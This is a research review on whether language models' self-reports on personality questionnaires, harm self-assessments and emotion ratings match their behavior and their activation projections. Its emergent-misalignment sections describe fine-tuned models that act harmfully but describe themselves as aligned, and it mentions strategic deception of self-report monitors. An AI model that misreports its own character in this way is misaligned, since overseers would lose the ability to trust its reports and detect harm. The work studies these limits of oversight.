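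The researchers also tried to stabilize the models by having each one play 30 detailed characters in turn. Self-reports became more consistent across conversations in three quarters of the model-task combinations, but the correlation between self-reports and behavior rose only to 0.09 for sycophancy and fell to 0.38 for honesty. No model that had lost its agreement regained it. Han and colleagues had found the same with agreeable characters, and Song and colleagues had a similar result with demographic ones. When Song and colleagues told models to answer as, for example, an older or a right-wing person, the values reported in the questionnaires shifted much as they do between real groups of Europeans, but the reply probabilities shifted in unrelated directions.

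### Stated intentions and implicit bias

The correlation in the implicit-bias task remained strong after the change of conversation, but it was negative. The stronger the stated intention to sort words without bias, the more stereotyped the sorting tended to be. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this with people who try hard to suppress a bias and end up showing more of it. They suggest that safety training has changed models' statements about bias more than the associations they learned from text. The correlation was strongest in the two Claude models (−0.97 and −0.95) and weak or absent in GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick.

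The scoring method allows a simpler explanation. Suppose a model rates its intention to be unbiased at 5 and its intention to sort quickly and intuitively at 2, then produces the same moderately stereotyped sorting, with a score of 0.4, after both sets of questions. This behavior counts as −0.4 when measured against the unbiased policy and +0.4 when measured against the intuitive one. The higher intention is paired with the lower score, so the correlation is −1 even though the model's behavior never changed. The near-perfect stability of the behavior (0.98) fits this explanation well.

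On this reading, the negative correlation means that models endorse fairness and sort words in a stereotyped way regardless, not that intending to be fair makes a model more biased. Either way, anyone who took the self-report at face value would misjudge the model's bias. The result is also weak support for the theory, although the researchers count it as a success. In people, stated and implicit attitudes usually have a weak positive correlation, and only occasionally a negative one.

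### What the answers may measure instead

If questionnaire scores predict so little about behavior, the stable differences between models' answers must come from something else. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, anxiety, empathy, values, styles of thinking and other topics. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and looked for the combination of scores that varied most across models.

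That dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation between models, and the next one for 12.0%. Scores on 32 of the 45 questionnaires had a correlation with it above 0.5 or below -0.5. Questionnaires meant to measure separate things were therefore largely measuring the same difference between models. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro were far apart on this dimension, as were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it was not simply a difference between developers.

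To identify the dimension, the researchers first looked at the items' wording. Models at one end agreed more with items about bodily sensations and distress, such as dizziness, trembling and grief, which suggested that the models differed in how readily they claimed experiences. The researchers then asked the models to answer as a typical human would, which lets a model agree that people feel dizzy without claiming to feel dizzy itself. Under this instruction, the models disagreed with one another less on some items. A score built from the models' original answers to those items correlated at 0.86 with the main dimension.

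Finally, three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis rated 300 of the items, of which 289 could be matched with the models' answers. Items about inner life tended to go with the experience-claiming end of the dimension. Items that most people would consider flattering to agree with tended to go with the other end, and this effect was larger. Both effects remained after the researchers controlled for the students' other ratings, but all six ratings together explained only 22% of the differences between items. The general lean toward high or low answers that Meyer and colleagues found may explain some of the rest.

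This could mislead someone who reads the scores as personality. For example, a model may disagree with the neuroticism item "I worry about things" because it has learned to deny having feelings, or because a calm assistant makes a better impression. Disagreeing for either reason lowers its neuroticism score but isn't a sign that it would stay calm when a user becomes hostile. Similarly, a model may reject every item about acting without thinking because impulsiveness sounds bad, and still tell a user to act on impulse, as most of the models in STAR did.

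Plisiecki and colleagues did not measure behavior, so a model's readiness to claim experiences could still predict some aspects of how it treats users. For instance, models that claim experiences more readily might also tend to present themselves as companions. Researchers would have to test each behavior separately, and the questionnaire's name would not tell them which behaviors its scores predict.

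## Do fine-tuned models describe their new traits accurately?

Self-reports rank released chat models poorly, partly because those models behave so similarly. Fine-tuning can produce much larger differences in behavior, which should be easier to detect from self-reports. If so, a developer could ask a model whether its training had gone wrong.

Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples makes a model broadly harmful, is a good test case because the training examples don't describe the model. If the model describes itself as harmful afterward, it didn't copy that description from the examples.

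### Models made harmful and then repaired

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 (full, mini and nano). They trained one copy of each on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and another on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then tried to repair each copy by training it further on correct answers to the same questions or secure solutions to the same tasks. With the unmodified models, this gave 15 models to compare.

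The researchers measured behavior with 320 prompts meant to provoke stereotypes, insults or dangerous advice. Each model answered every prompt ten times. The unmodified GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severely harmful), and only the worst rating for each prompt counted.

The researchers tested in four ways whether each model considered itself harmless or harmful. The model chose between the two words, placed itself on a scale from 0 to 10, and rated how well statements about its harmlessness described it. In the fourth, indirect test, the prompt stated, for example, that harmless agents answer in French and harmful ones in German, and the researchers noted which language the model used to answer an unrelated question. They averaged the four results into a self-assessment score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

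| Training | Judged harm (1–5): full | mini | nano | Self-assessed harm (0–1): full | mini | nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.29 | 1.32 | 1.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Wrong trivia | 4.20 | 3.39 | 3.93 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Wrong trivia, then correct trivia | 1.72 | 3.09 | 3.38 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Insecure code | 2.66 | 3.23 | 1.85 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 1.69 | 2.28 | 1.94 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

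All six misaligned models rated themselves more harmful than the unmodified model of the same size. Across the 15 models, the rank correlation between self-assessed and judged harm was 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that developers can learn something about a model's safety by asking it, although they don't consider self-reports sufficient for oversight.

### Where the correlation comes from

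The three unmodified models are near the bottom of both scales, and the three trained only on wrong trivia are at or near the top of both, which raises the pooled correlation. Recalculated from the averages in the table, the correlation is 0.79 for all 15 models, about 0.66 without the unmodified models, and about 0.21 for the nine that remain when the models trained only on wrong trivia are also excluded.

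The correlation of 0.79 depends on the extreme cases and drops to 0.21 without them. Self-assessment distinguished drastically changed models from unchanged ones, but there is little evidence that it accurately ranked the models in between. The 0.21 isn't a better estimate of the true relation, because leaving out extreme cases lowers almost any correlation. It is also based on only nine pairs of scores, and rank correlations between nine unrelated pairs would have a standard deviation of about 0.35 by chance.

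Some of the errors would matter in practice. The repaired nano trivia model and the unrepaired mini trivia model were judged almost equally harmful, at 3.38 and 3.39, but they rated their own harmfulness at 0.17 and 0.59. Training on correct trivia removed most of the nano model's self-described harmfulness but much less of its harmful behavior, so a developer who relied on self-assessment to check the repair would have been falsely reassured. In the mini code model, the repair lowered judged harm from 3.23 to 2.28, while self-assessed harm rose slightly.

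Part of the mismatch may arise because the judge score counts only the worst of ten answers. A model that usually answers harmlessly but occasionally gives a terrible answer gets a high judge score, even though "harmless" might be a fair description of its typical answer. Self-assessments also depended on the question format. The misaligned trivia models rated themselves very harmful when choosing between two words, and least harmful when giving a number from 0 to 10.

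Questions about hypothetical choices may work better. Vaugrante and colleagues also asked the models such questions, including whether they would avoid harm or accept it when it served their goals. The share of harmful choices had a rank correlation with judged harm of 0.90 across the 15 models and about 0.5 across the same nine as before. This fits Kocielnik and colleagues' finding that stated intentions predict behavior better than broad traits do, but nine models are too few to be confident that questions about choices work better.

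The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a standard human questionnaire, was less sensitive than asking the models directly whether they were harmful. It has respondents rate how well 36 statements about moral matters describe them. The researchers rescaled the answers so that −0.5 matches the unmodified models' general moral orientation and 0.5 is its opposite. On the items about caring for others, the unmodified models averaged −0.43 and the misaligned trivia models averaged 0.15. The misaligned code models averaged −0.37, close to the unmodified models, although their judged harm was 2.58 compared with 1.30 for the unmodified models. When asked directly whether they were harmful, the same code models averaged 0.36, compared with 0.02 before training. The repaired mini trivia model scored about the same on care as the unmodified mini model (−0.49 and −0.50), although its judged harm was more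 than twice as high.

### Harmful models that describe themselves as aligned

A later study, with one author in common, found a sharper form of disagreement. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six narrow datasets and measured harmful behavior with 350 similar prompts and a different judge, GPT-4o mini.

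In the first test of self-description, a model read two descriptions of AI systems and chose the one it resembled more. For example, one system might be cautious and challenge harmful stereotypes, while the other might consider gender equality unnecessary. Each model saw 150 such pairs. In the second test, the model saw one of its own answers next to a substitute and chose the one it would be more likely to write. If its own answer was harmful, the substitute was harmless, and vice versa. The researchers repeated both tests with Llama 3.1 70B.

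| Fine-tuning data | Qwen: prompts with a harmful answer in ten tries | Qwen: chose the misaligned description | Llama: chose the misaligned description | Llama: chose its own harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 95% | 90% |
| Extreme sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 81% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 76% | 67% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% | 1% | 25% |
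| Security advice | 97% | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% | 14% | 41% |

All six fine-tunes behave harmfully. Weckauff and colleagues call the first three coherent because they describe themselves accordingly, and the other three inverted because they describe themselves as aligned. The Qwen model trained on security advice gave harmful answers to the largest share of prompts but chose the aligned description every time. A monitor based on this question would miss three of the six harmful Qwen models, including this one.

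The second test showed the same division. The Qwen model trained on financial advice chose its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was clearly harmful, but no more often than chance when it was harmless. The one trained on insecure code chose its own answer 97% of the time when it was harmless and 14% of the time when it was clearly harmful.

This is weaker confirmation than it seems. One option is harmful and the other harmless, so a model can produce this pattern by choosing the answer that fits its self-description, without recognizing its own writing. The insecure-code model chose the harmless option 97% of the time when that was its own answer and 86% of the time when it was the substitute. The second test may therefore measure much the same thing as the first.

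The gap between 0% and nearly 100% in the first test is probably exaggerated, because models answered each item ten times and the researchers counted only the majority choice. A model that chose the aligned description six times out of ten on every item would score 0%, the same as one that always chose it.

The graded self-assessment from the earlier study gives a less extreme result. On a scale from aligned (0) to misaligned (1), the inverted Qwen models scored between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the unmodified model. GPT-4.1 mini and nano had scored 0.35 and 0.25 on the same scale after training on insecure code. The two studies' results are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest. Narrow training on code shifted these models' self-descriptions partway toward misaligned. A developer could notice this shift by comparing graded scores before and after training, but would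 miss it by asking only which of two descriptions fits.

### Predicting the harm of a particular answer

The six fine-tuned models also predicted their behavior on individual prompts. Before answering, each model estimated the score a judge would give its answer. All six overestimated the harm when their answers turned out harmless and underestimated it when their answers turned out harmful.

Seeing the finished answer helped the models only modestly. They made the same kind of error when they rated one another's answers, so at least part of the problem is how they judge harm rather than how well they know themselves. The pattern also might not be specific to misalignment, because noisy estimates of any quantity tend to be too high for low values and too low for high ones.

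The coherent models were no better than the inverted ones at identifying which of their answers would cause harm. A model can accept a description of a misaligned system as its own and still do this poorly. Developers may be able to use self-descriptions to decide which models to investigate, but not to decide which answers to block.

### Why the two groups differ

Weckauff and colleagues explain the coherent models with the persona selection model, the theory that training makes some of the characters a model can play more likely than others. Examples of dangerous medical advice are evidence that the assistant is a malicious character, and a malicious character would plausibly call itself misaligned. The model can give that answer just by staying in character, without inspecting its internal state.

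The inverted models are harder to explain this way. The researchers suggest that some datasets strengthen the traits that cause harmful behavior without strengthening those that shift self-description, but they do not identify which properties of the data are responsible.

Subject matter alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since both groups include professional advice. The three datasets in the coherent group all come from one earlier paper, while the other three come from two other papers. Differences in how the researchers wrote the examples, such as how blatant the bad advice is, could therefore matter as much as the subject. Testing matched examples for each subject would help separate the two effects.

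### Big Five traits trained on purpose

Training a Big Five trait into a model may also teach the model to describe itself as having that trait. *Persona Cartography* (2026) reports this kind of training on six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. For each trait, the researchers trained two LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights), one meant to strengthen the trait and the other to weaken it.

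In the first stage of training, a separate teacher model wrote two answers to each question, one that expressed the intended character and one that didn't, and the adapted model learned to prefer the first. In the second stage, the adapted model learned from transcripts in which it reflected on itself and talked with itself in character. The process started from first-person statements about having the trait. The training therefore taught a model both to behave like an extravert and to describe itself as one.

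Self-reports came from a multiple-choice test called TRAIT, and behavior scores came from a judge model calibrated against a human-validated panel. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each of the ten adapters changed both the self-report and the judge score for its own trait more than it changed those for the other four traits. Scaling an adapter up generally increased its effect.

This is good evidence that the training works, but weaker evidence that a questionnaire can replace a judge. The training targeted both scores, so a model might have learned the right self-description even if its behavior had hardly changed. Agreement across adapters that strengthen a trait and adapters that weaken it also resembles a pooled correlation, and it doesn't show that the questionnaire could rank several models all trained to be extraverted. For most of the other models, the trait evaluation used only the questionnaire.

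The training also changed the models' behavior in situations unlike the questionnaire, not just their answers about themselves. Gemma-3-27B showed more frustration with impossible puzzles when the researchers strengthened its neuroticism, and less when they weakened it.

The results for sycophancy are harder to interpret. One test measured how often Llama apologized after a user wrongly objected to its answer. Strengthening agreeableness changed this rate, but a control adapter, trained with the same procedure to leave all five traits unchanged, changed it almost as much. Much of the change may therefore come from the training procedure rather than from agreeableness.

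A trait's name can also suggest the wrong prediction. Lowering agreeableness made Llama comply with harmful requests more often, although one might expect it to refuse more. The researchers defined agreeableness to include concern for others as well as compliance, and reducing that concern may have made the model refuse less.

*Behaviour*, an unpublished research log from Personality in weight space, reports correlations from −0.23 to 0.40 between questionnaire and judge scores across 100 single-trait adapters of Qwen3.5-4B. The model agreed with most questionnaire items even before training, with an average answer of 4.00 out of 5. The −0.23 correlation is between neuroticism and judged emotional stability, so a negative sign is expected.

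### When self-descriptions follow behavior

A large change in behavior makes an accurate self-description more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The GPT-4.1 models trained on wrong trivia changed most and described themselves as harmful, while the partly repaired ones assessed themselves unreliably. Yet the Qwen model trained on security advice also changed drastically, and it identified with the aligned system every time. So if a model suddenly starts describing itself as worse, that is a good reason to investigate it, but an unchanged self-report is weak evidence that it is safe.

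How closely a question matches the trained behavior also matters. Vaugrante and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models trained to write insecure code or make risky decisions could describe those habits when asked about them directly. To say whether it is misaligned, a model trained on insecure code must also generalize from a programming habit to its overall character. The moral questionnaire was even further from the trained behavior, and it barely detected the change in the code models. But closeness doesn't explain why training on bad medical advice and bad legal advice had such different effects on answers to the same general questions.

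Training a model on data about itself can change how it describes itself without a similar change in its behavior. Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned models on 600 examples in which an assistant claimed to be conscious, either before or after training them on harmful financial, medical or sports advice. When the consciousness examples came first, the finished models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the advice, but gave harmful answers about equally often. When the consciousness examples came second, both self-rated misalignment and the rate of harmful answers fell. Examples in which the assistant denied being conscious reduced harmful answers by a similar amount, so claiming consciousness was probably not the main cause of that reduction.

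For traits trained on purpose, a cleaner test would compare adapters from before and after the stage that teaches self-description. *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), a persona-curvature wiki draft from the same project as the research log, makes this comparison and reports that the stage moved self-reports only slightly further in the trained direction. If that holds for other models, training on in-character answers alone may account for most of the shift, and agreement between questionnaire and judge would be less artificial than the training method suggests. But the result comes from one small model whose questionnaire answers mostly reflected its tendency to agree.

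None of these models had been trained to conceal its character. Vaugrante and colleagues warn that a model capable of strategic deception might describe itself falsely even if it could detect its own misalignment. Leaving self-descriptions out of the training data would make a questionnaire a fairer test of whether training worked, but the answers could still be false if the model hides what it has learned.

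## Do projections agree with questionnaire answers?

A fine-tuned model can behave harmfully and still describe itself as harmless on a questionnaire. Its trait projections could alert a developer to the problem, but not if they match the questionnaire answers, because then both measurements would be misleading in the same way. How closely the two agree therefore matters separately from how well either predicts behavior.

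Agreement can mean a correlation at rest, where the researcher leaves the model unchanged and checks whether its self-ratings tend to be higher when its projections are higher. It can also mean a response to steering, where the researcher steers the model and checks whether its answers change. A model can show either one without the other. Suppose its self-rating r depends slightly on its projection p and mostly on other influences e, such as the wording of the item:

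r = 5 + 0.1p + e

Suppose a rating r equals 0.1p + e, where p is the projection and e is everything else that affects the rating. If p and e vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 in ordinary use, the correlation between r and p is 0.1 / √(0.01 + 1), or about 0.10, and the projection accounts for only 1% of the variation in ratings. Steering p from −10 to 10 still raises the rating by 2 points, because it takes the activation far outside its ordinary range. When a prompt determines both the projection and the answer, the two can correlate strongly even though steering may not change the answer.

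A developer who wants to replace a questionnaire with a projection needs to know how well the projection correlates with the questionnaire answers without steering. Steering experiments provide evidence about mechanism instead. If steering changes the answers, this suggests that the model uses information along the direction when it answers.

### Questionnaire scores for fictional characters

*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* built its trait directions from questionnaire scores. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and briefly explain each answer. The model disagreed with "I feel little concern for others" as the mobster Tony Soprano, citing his loyalty to family and friends, and strongly agreed as the media tycoon Logan Roy. The researchers used the answers to give each character five trait scores and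 used the explanations as the character's description.

The model then read each description and answered ten general questions in keeping with it. The questions ranged from one about a difficult decision, which left room for personality, to one about the primary colors, which left almost none. Linear regression on the resulting activations gave one direction per trait in every layer. The five directions were nearly at right angles to one another, so they did not all represent the same general difference between likable and unlikable characters.

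To test the directions on new material, the researchers used adjectives that personality research associates with the high or low end of each trait. They prompted the model to answer in keeping with each adjective and projected the activation at the last prompt token. The projections cleanly separated the two groups of adjectives for all five traits, most clearly in the middle and late layers. The directions therefore represent something broader than the questionnaire's wording. This test is fairly easy, though, because the adjectives come only from opposite ends of each trait.

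The scores in this study describe characters that Llama can play, not Llama itself. The study shows that Llama represents the Big Five in a form that a linear projection can recover, which is necessary for projections and self-reports to agree. It doesn't show whether the model's answers about itself follow its own projections. Those answers may also depend on factors that don't affect role-play. For example, Plisiecki and colleagues found that models differ mainly in how readily they claim to have experiences, which shouldn't affect the answers a model gives as Tony Soprano.

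The scores and the descriptions also have a common source, because the model wrote each explanation to justify the answer it had just given. When it later read the explanations, its activations could reflect those answers fairly directly. The adjective test does not have this problem, so its result is more convincing.

### Steering a forced choice

The same researchers tested whether steering along the extraversion direction changes how the model describes itself. They listed ten statements, five typical of extraverts and five of introverts, and had the model choose the five that fit it best. As the steering strength increased, the choices moved from all introverted to all extraverted, in steps rather than smoothly. The direction computed from average activations over the prompt worked reliably. The one from responses was less reliable, and the one from the last prompt token did not work.

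When the prompt included a description of an extraverted character, steering along the trait direction no longer changed the questionnaire answers. The model chose extraverted statements at every steering strength, including strengths that had previously produced introverted choices. Stronger steering might have overridden the prompt, but it turned the model's output into gibberish.

Steering also seemed to have little effect on open-ended answers, such as a reply to a dissatisfied customer. The researchers read these answers but did not score them, so they could have missed a small effect. Their method may also work better on short answers. They added the direction at the final token of the input, just before the model makes its choice. In a long answer, the model has many more tokens in which to return to its usual behavior.

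In the experiment, a trait direction appeared to change a model's self-description more than its behavior. However, the forced choices covered only extraversion, and five of the ten statements came from the questionnaire that supplied the scores for the regression.

### A questionnaire scored as behavior

*PERSONA* seems to report much better agreement. The researchers built directions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each end of every Big Five trait, such as "outgoing" and "solitary" for extraversion. They steered the model at strengths from −1 to 2 and scored it on the BFI-44, a standard 44-item Big Five questionnaire. The correlation between steering strength and score was above 0.9 for most traits.

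However, the model did not rate itself. The researchers considered self-report items unsuitable for language models, partly because Han and colleagues found that such answers often diverge from behavior. They had GPT-4o rewrite the items as scenarios. The steered model responded to each scenario, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the response from 1 to 5. Despite the questionnaire's name, these are judge scores, so the correlations show that steering changes judged behavior.

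A correlation with steering strength also doesn't show how large the effect is. In a separate test on other questions, GPT-4.1-mini rated the steered responses from 0 to 100. The last column shows the correlation calculated from the four averages in each row.

| Direction | Strength −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Correlation with strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 | 0.98 |
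| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 | 0.98 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 | 0.76 |

Steering raised the outgoing score by 74.5 points and the self-interested score by only 16, but the correlations are equal because any fairly steady rise gives a correlation near 1. The researchers attribute the small effect on self-interest to safety training. The dependable direction, which represents high conscientiousness, could lower the score but not raise it. It leveled off in the questionnaire scenarios as well. The unsteered model already scored 93.5, so the score had almost no room to rise.

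The judge's scores look sound. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro also rated the responses in this second test, and the three judges' averages differed by at most 3.4 points for any trait and strength. That check did not include the questionnaire scenarios, but three human experts rated 200 responses to them. The experts' average ratings correlated with GPT-4.1-mini's at 0.88 to 0.94, depending on the direction. Each correlation pools responses from all four steering strengths, so large, obvious differences probably account for much of the agreement.

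The directions also had fairly specific effects on judged behavior. As compassionate steering increased from −1 to 2, with outgoing steering held at a strength of 1, judged agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while judged extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1.

### Self-descriptions and free text under the same steering

Testing whether steering affects self-descriptions and behavior equally requires measuring both in the same steered model. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) did this in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, where they steered models with prompt instructions, directions added to the activations, and two kinds of fine-tuning. One trains the model to imitate examples, and the other trains it to prefer one of two answers.

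The study measured the Big Five in three ways. The model filled in a multiple-choice inventory. It also gave advice, in its own words, about everyday situations from TRAIT, and GPT-4o scored the advice for the trait being measured. Finally, a classifier trained on human-written essays estimated the trait from the model's writing style. *Persona Cartography* also used TRAIT, but as a multiple-choice self-report test.

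Both kinds of fine-tuning strongly affected the extraversion score on the inventory but had weaker effects on the advice and writing style. A developer who checked only the inventory would have overestimated how much the training changed the model's behavior. Trait directions did better on free text. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues added a trait direction to a few middle layers, it matched or beat the best prompt on both free-text measures. Adding it to every layer made the inventory results worse.

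Agreeableness scores on the inventory were harder to change with a trait direction. The researchers suggest that the direction made the model's tone warmer without consistently making it commit to helping or cooperating, which the inventory counts as agreeable.

The emotion experiments measured the same kind of mismatch between free text and self-reports. For the self-report, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct picked its current emotion from a list. For free text, it described its feelings, recounted an invented memory or continued an ambiguous story, and GPT-4o identified the emotion. One set of directions, added to all layers, produced the intended emotion in 72.7% of free texts but only 1.7% of self-reports. Another set, added only to layers 16 and 17, produced it in 74.5% of free texts and 98.6% of self-reports.

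The choice of layer explains part of this. Steering at many of the layers from 8 to 17 changed free text effectively, but only layers 16 and 17 also changed the self-reports. The data used to derive the directions also mattered, as the next table shows for directions added to layers 16 and 17 at the same strength. GoEmotions and CARER contain human-written text with emotion labels, and EmotionQuery contains questions meant to evoke emotions.

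| Source of the directions | Intended emotion in free text | Intended emotion in self-report |
|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions, one classifier per emotion | 73.2% | 98.6% |
| GoEmotions, one classifier for all emotions | 91.7% | 35.7% |
| EmotionQuery | 80.9% | 24.0% |
| CARER | 84.1% | 2.0% |

The directions that changed self-reports most were the least effective at steering free text, so a direction that steers behavior won't necessarily change questionnaire answers, or vice versa. The reason may be that free text depends on whether a direction encourages emotional wording in general, while a choice from a list depends on whether the direction favors the name of one emotion over the others.

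The 98.6% figure is also unusually high. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues added directions to the middle layers of three other models, the best result they list for each was between 58.6% and 77.1%. At the strengths that produced those results, the models' text scored below 2 out of 5 for coherence.

Instructions in the prompt had a different effect. Even when they asked for a very slight emotion, the model chose the intended label every time, but the emotion appeared in only 59.6% of its free texts. A model told it is slightly angry can repeat this without writing angrily, much as models told to be agreeable reported agreeableness without becoming more sycophantic.

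### Ratings and projections in an unsteered model

All of these experiments intervene in the model by giving it a character, steering it or training it. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, measured the correlation without intervening. They studied eight chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and four emotional or mental states: wellbeing (sad to happy), interest (bored to interested), focus (distracted to focused) and impulsivity (planning to impulsive).

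Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user, mostly on everyday topics such as moving house on a budget. After every response, the researchers added a question to a copy of the conversation, such as "could you rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9?" They then discarded the copy so the questions could not influence later turns. For each rating, they used the average of all ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, rather than the single digit it would print. If a model gives 5 a probability of 60% and 6 a probability of 40%, its rating is 5.4.

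They built a direction for each state from opposite system prompts. They took projections averaged over the model's response before the question, and at the token that opens its answer to the question. As a control, they also took projections at the token that opens the model's reply to the user's actual next message. The table shows how many standard deviations the rating rises for each standard deviation increase in the projection, adjusted for the turn and averaged over the eight models.

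| State | Projection before the question | Projection after the question | Projection after the user's next message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The projection measured before the question accounted for an average of 1.0% of the variation in ratings within a conversation, compared with 8.4% for the projection measured after it. So the ratings had almost no relation to the model's state while it was writing, which is the state a user would want to know about. Asking about that earlier state (for example, how happy the model had been while writing its last response) instead of its current one raised the relation with the earlier projection only slightly, by at most 0.05 across the four states.

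A poor set of directions could also produce these results, but Martorell and Bianchi checked theirs against behavior. Steering along each direction changed the text enough for a judge model to pick the correct one of two responses more often than chance, typically 82% of the time. They also regenerated some responses with an instruction to sound, for example, as happy or as sad as possible, then removed the instruction and projected the new text. The happy versions had higher projections than the sad ones. Every state in every model showed the same pattern, and all but one of the differences were statistically significant. The projections therefore tracked the mood of the model's text, which the ratings mostly failed to do.

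The ratings and projections moved in opposite directions over the conversation. From the first turn to the tenth, the average wellbeing rating rose by 0.70 points while the projection fell by 0.63 standard deviations, and interest and focus diverged in the same way. In Llama 8B and Gemma 4B, the relation between the wellbeing rating and its projection was negative without adjusting for the turn and positive after adjusting for it, an example of Simpson's paradox.

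### How the question changes the state

The stronger relation after the question is less encouraging than it looks, because asking for a rating itself changed the projection by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the user's ordinary next message. It also made the projection less related to those in the rest of the conversation. The median correlation was 0.50 between projections at the start of consecutive ordinary replies, but 0.12 when one of the two readings came after a rating question.

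A question about the length of the last response, which mentions no feelings, changed the projections just as much. On average, every question the researchers tried moved the models toward sadness, boredom, distraction and impulsiveness, probably because the questions demanded a bare number. The system prompt for boredom told the model to keep its responses minimal, so the interest direction probably also distinguishes full answers from curt ones. If so, any question that allows only a single-digit answer would move the projection toward boredom.

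This general shift does not explain the relation after the happiness question, because the projection after the length question hardly predicted the happiness rating. But the model computes its rating from the activation at the start of the answer. As Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge, a projection at that token may pick up the rating itself as well as the state it describes.

The ratings were also not very specific to the state in question. Martorell and Bianchi compared each rating with the projections for all four states after the question. The matching projection had the strongest relation in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state, when random choice would give 8. In Llama 8B, the wellbeing rating had a relation of 0.77 with the interest projection but only 0.10 with the wellbeing projection. A more sensitive test found that ratings were related to their matching projections slightly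 more strongly than chance would predict, so they contain a little information about the specific state.

Ratings of different states tended to rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 0.23, while the projections did not. Similarity between the four directions explains little of this. A general tendency to give high or low numbers, like the one Meyer and colleagues found in personality questionnaires, would produce this pattern, as would a tendency to rate the overall mood of the conversation. A model's ratings of itself correlated with its ratings of "the assistant" in the third person (0.31 to 0.44, depending on the state) and almost as strongly with its ratings of the user (0.27 to 0.38). For focus, the correlation with the user ratings was the stronger of the two.

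Larger models were better at distinguishing themselves from the user, but their ratings were no more closely related to projections taken before the question. The tested models are far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and the researchers ran them at reduced numerical precision. For more capable models, Martorell and Bianchi cite Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which reports at most moderate correlations between numeric sentiment ratings and emotion projections. Those projections were also taken after the question.

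### Steering before or after the question

In this study, ratings responded to steering even when they barely correlated with projections without it. When Martorell and Bianchi steered the models throughout the conversation, the question and the answer, ratings changed in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations and in the opposite direction in two. Moving from the negative to the positive setting changed ratings by an average of 2.1 points for wellbeing and 0.9 to 1.0 points for the other states.

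Not all of this effect is specific to the directions. In the two smallest Llama models, the researchers also steered along 20 random directions of the same size. The real direction changed the rating more than every random one in only four of the eight cases.

The researchers steered the 3-billion-parameter Llama model at different points in the conversation to find where the influence on its ratings comes from. A language model can draw on the activations of earlier tokens, so if a rating reflected the model's earlier state, steering its previous response should change the next rating. Steering only that response shifted the response's projection by 9 to 16 times the usual standard deviation but barely changed the rating. Steering everything before the question also had little effect, except on focus, where it produced 29% of the change from full steering. Steering from the question onward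 produced 68% to 104% of the full change, depending on the state.

The experiment covers one small model, whose wellbeing rating responded weakly to steering of any kind. Still, the response to steering suggests that the model uses information along these directions when it chooses a number. However, it mainly uses the activations produced while it reads the question and begins its answer, and these have little to do with its state just before the question.

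### From passing states to traits

Martorell and Bianchi studied passing states such as boredom, whereas sycophancy and extraversion are supposed to be lasting tendencies. The questions in a trait questionnaire are about what the respondent is usually like, and each score averages many answers, so the scores should be less noisy than a single rating. Traits also differ between models and between fine-tunes, while the study analyzed differences within each model's conversations. Its low figures therefore don't indicate how well Big Five scores and projections would agree across a set of models.

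Their findings about how asking a question affects projections are more likely to carry over. If a question about the length of a response can shift projections by three standard deviations, a personality item in the same format may well do the same. A researcher who reads a trait projection while the model fills in a questionnaire may then be measuring a state that the questionnaire created. Taking readings from ordinary text before the model sees any item avoids this problem and keeps the model's answer out of the projection.

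The test for specificity also applies to traits. After the question, the average relation between a rating and its matching projection was positive and statistically significant for all four states, but another state's projection usually predicted the rating better. A researcher who calculated only the matching pairs would have missed this and concluded that the models could report each state.

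## Which comes closer to behavior when both are taken on the same model?

Most studies so far test either projections or questionnaires, and they use different models and measure different kinds of behavior. Comparing their correlations can't settle which method is better, because some behavior is easier to predict. A direct comparison needs both measurements on the same model and one record of behavior to check them against.

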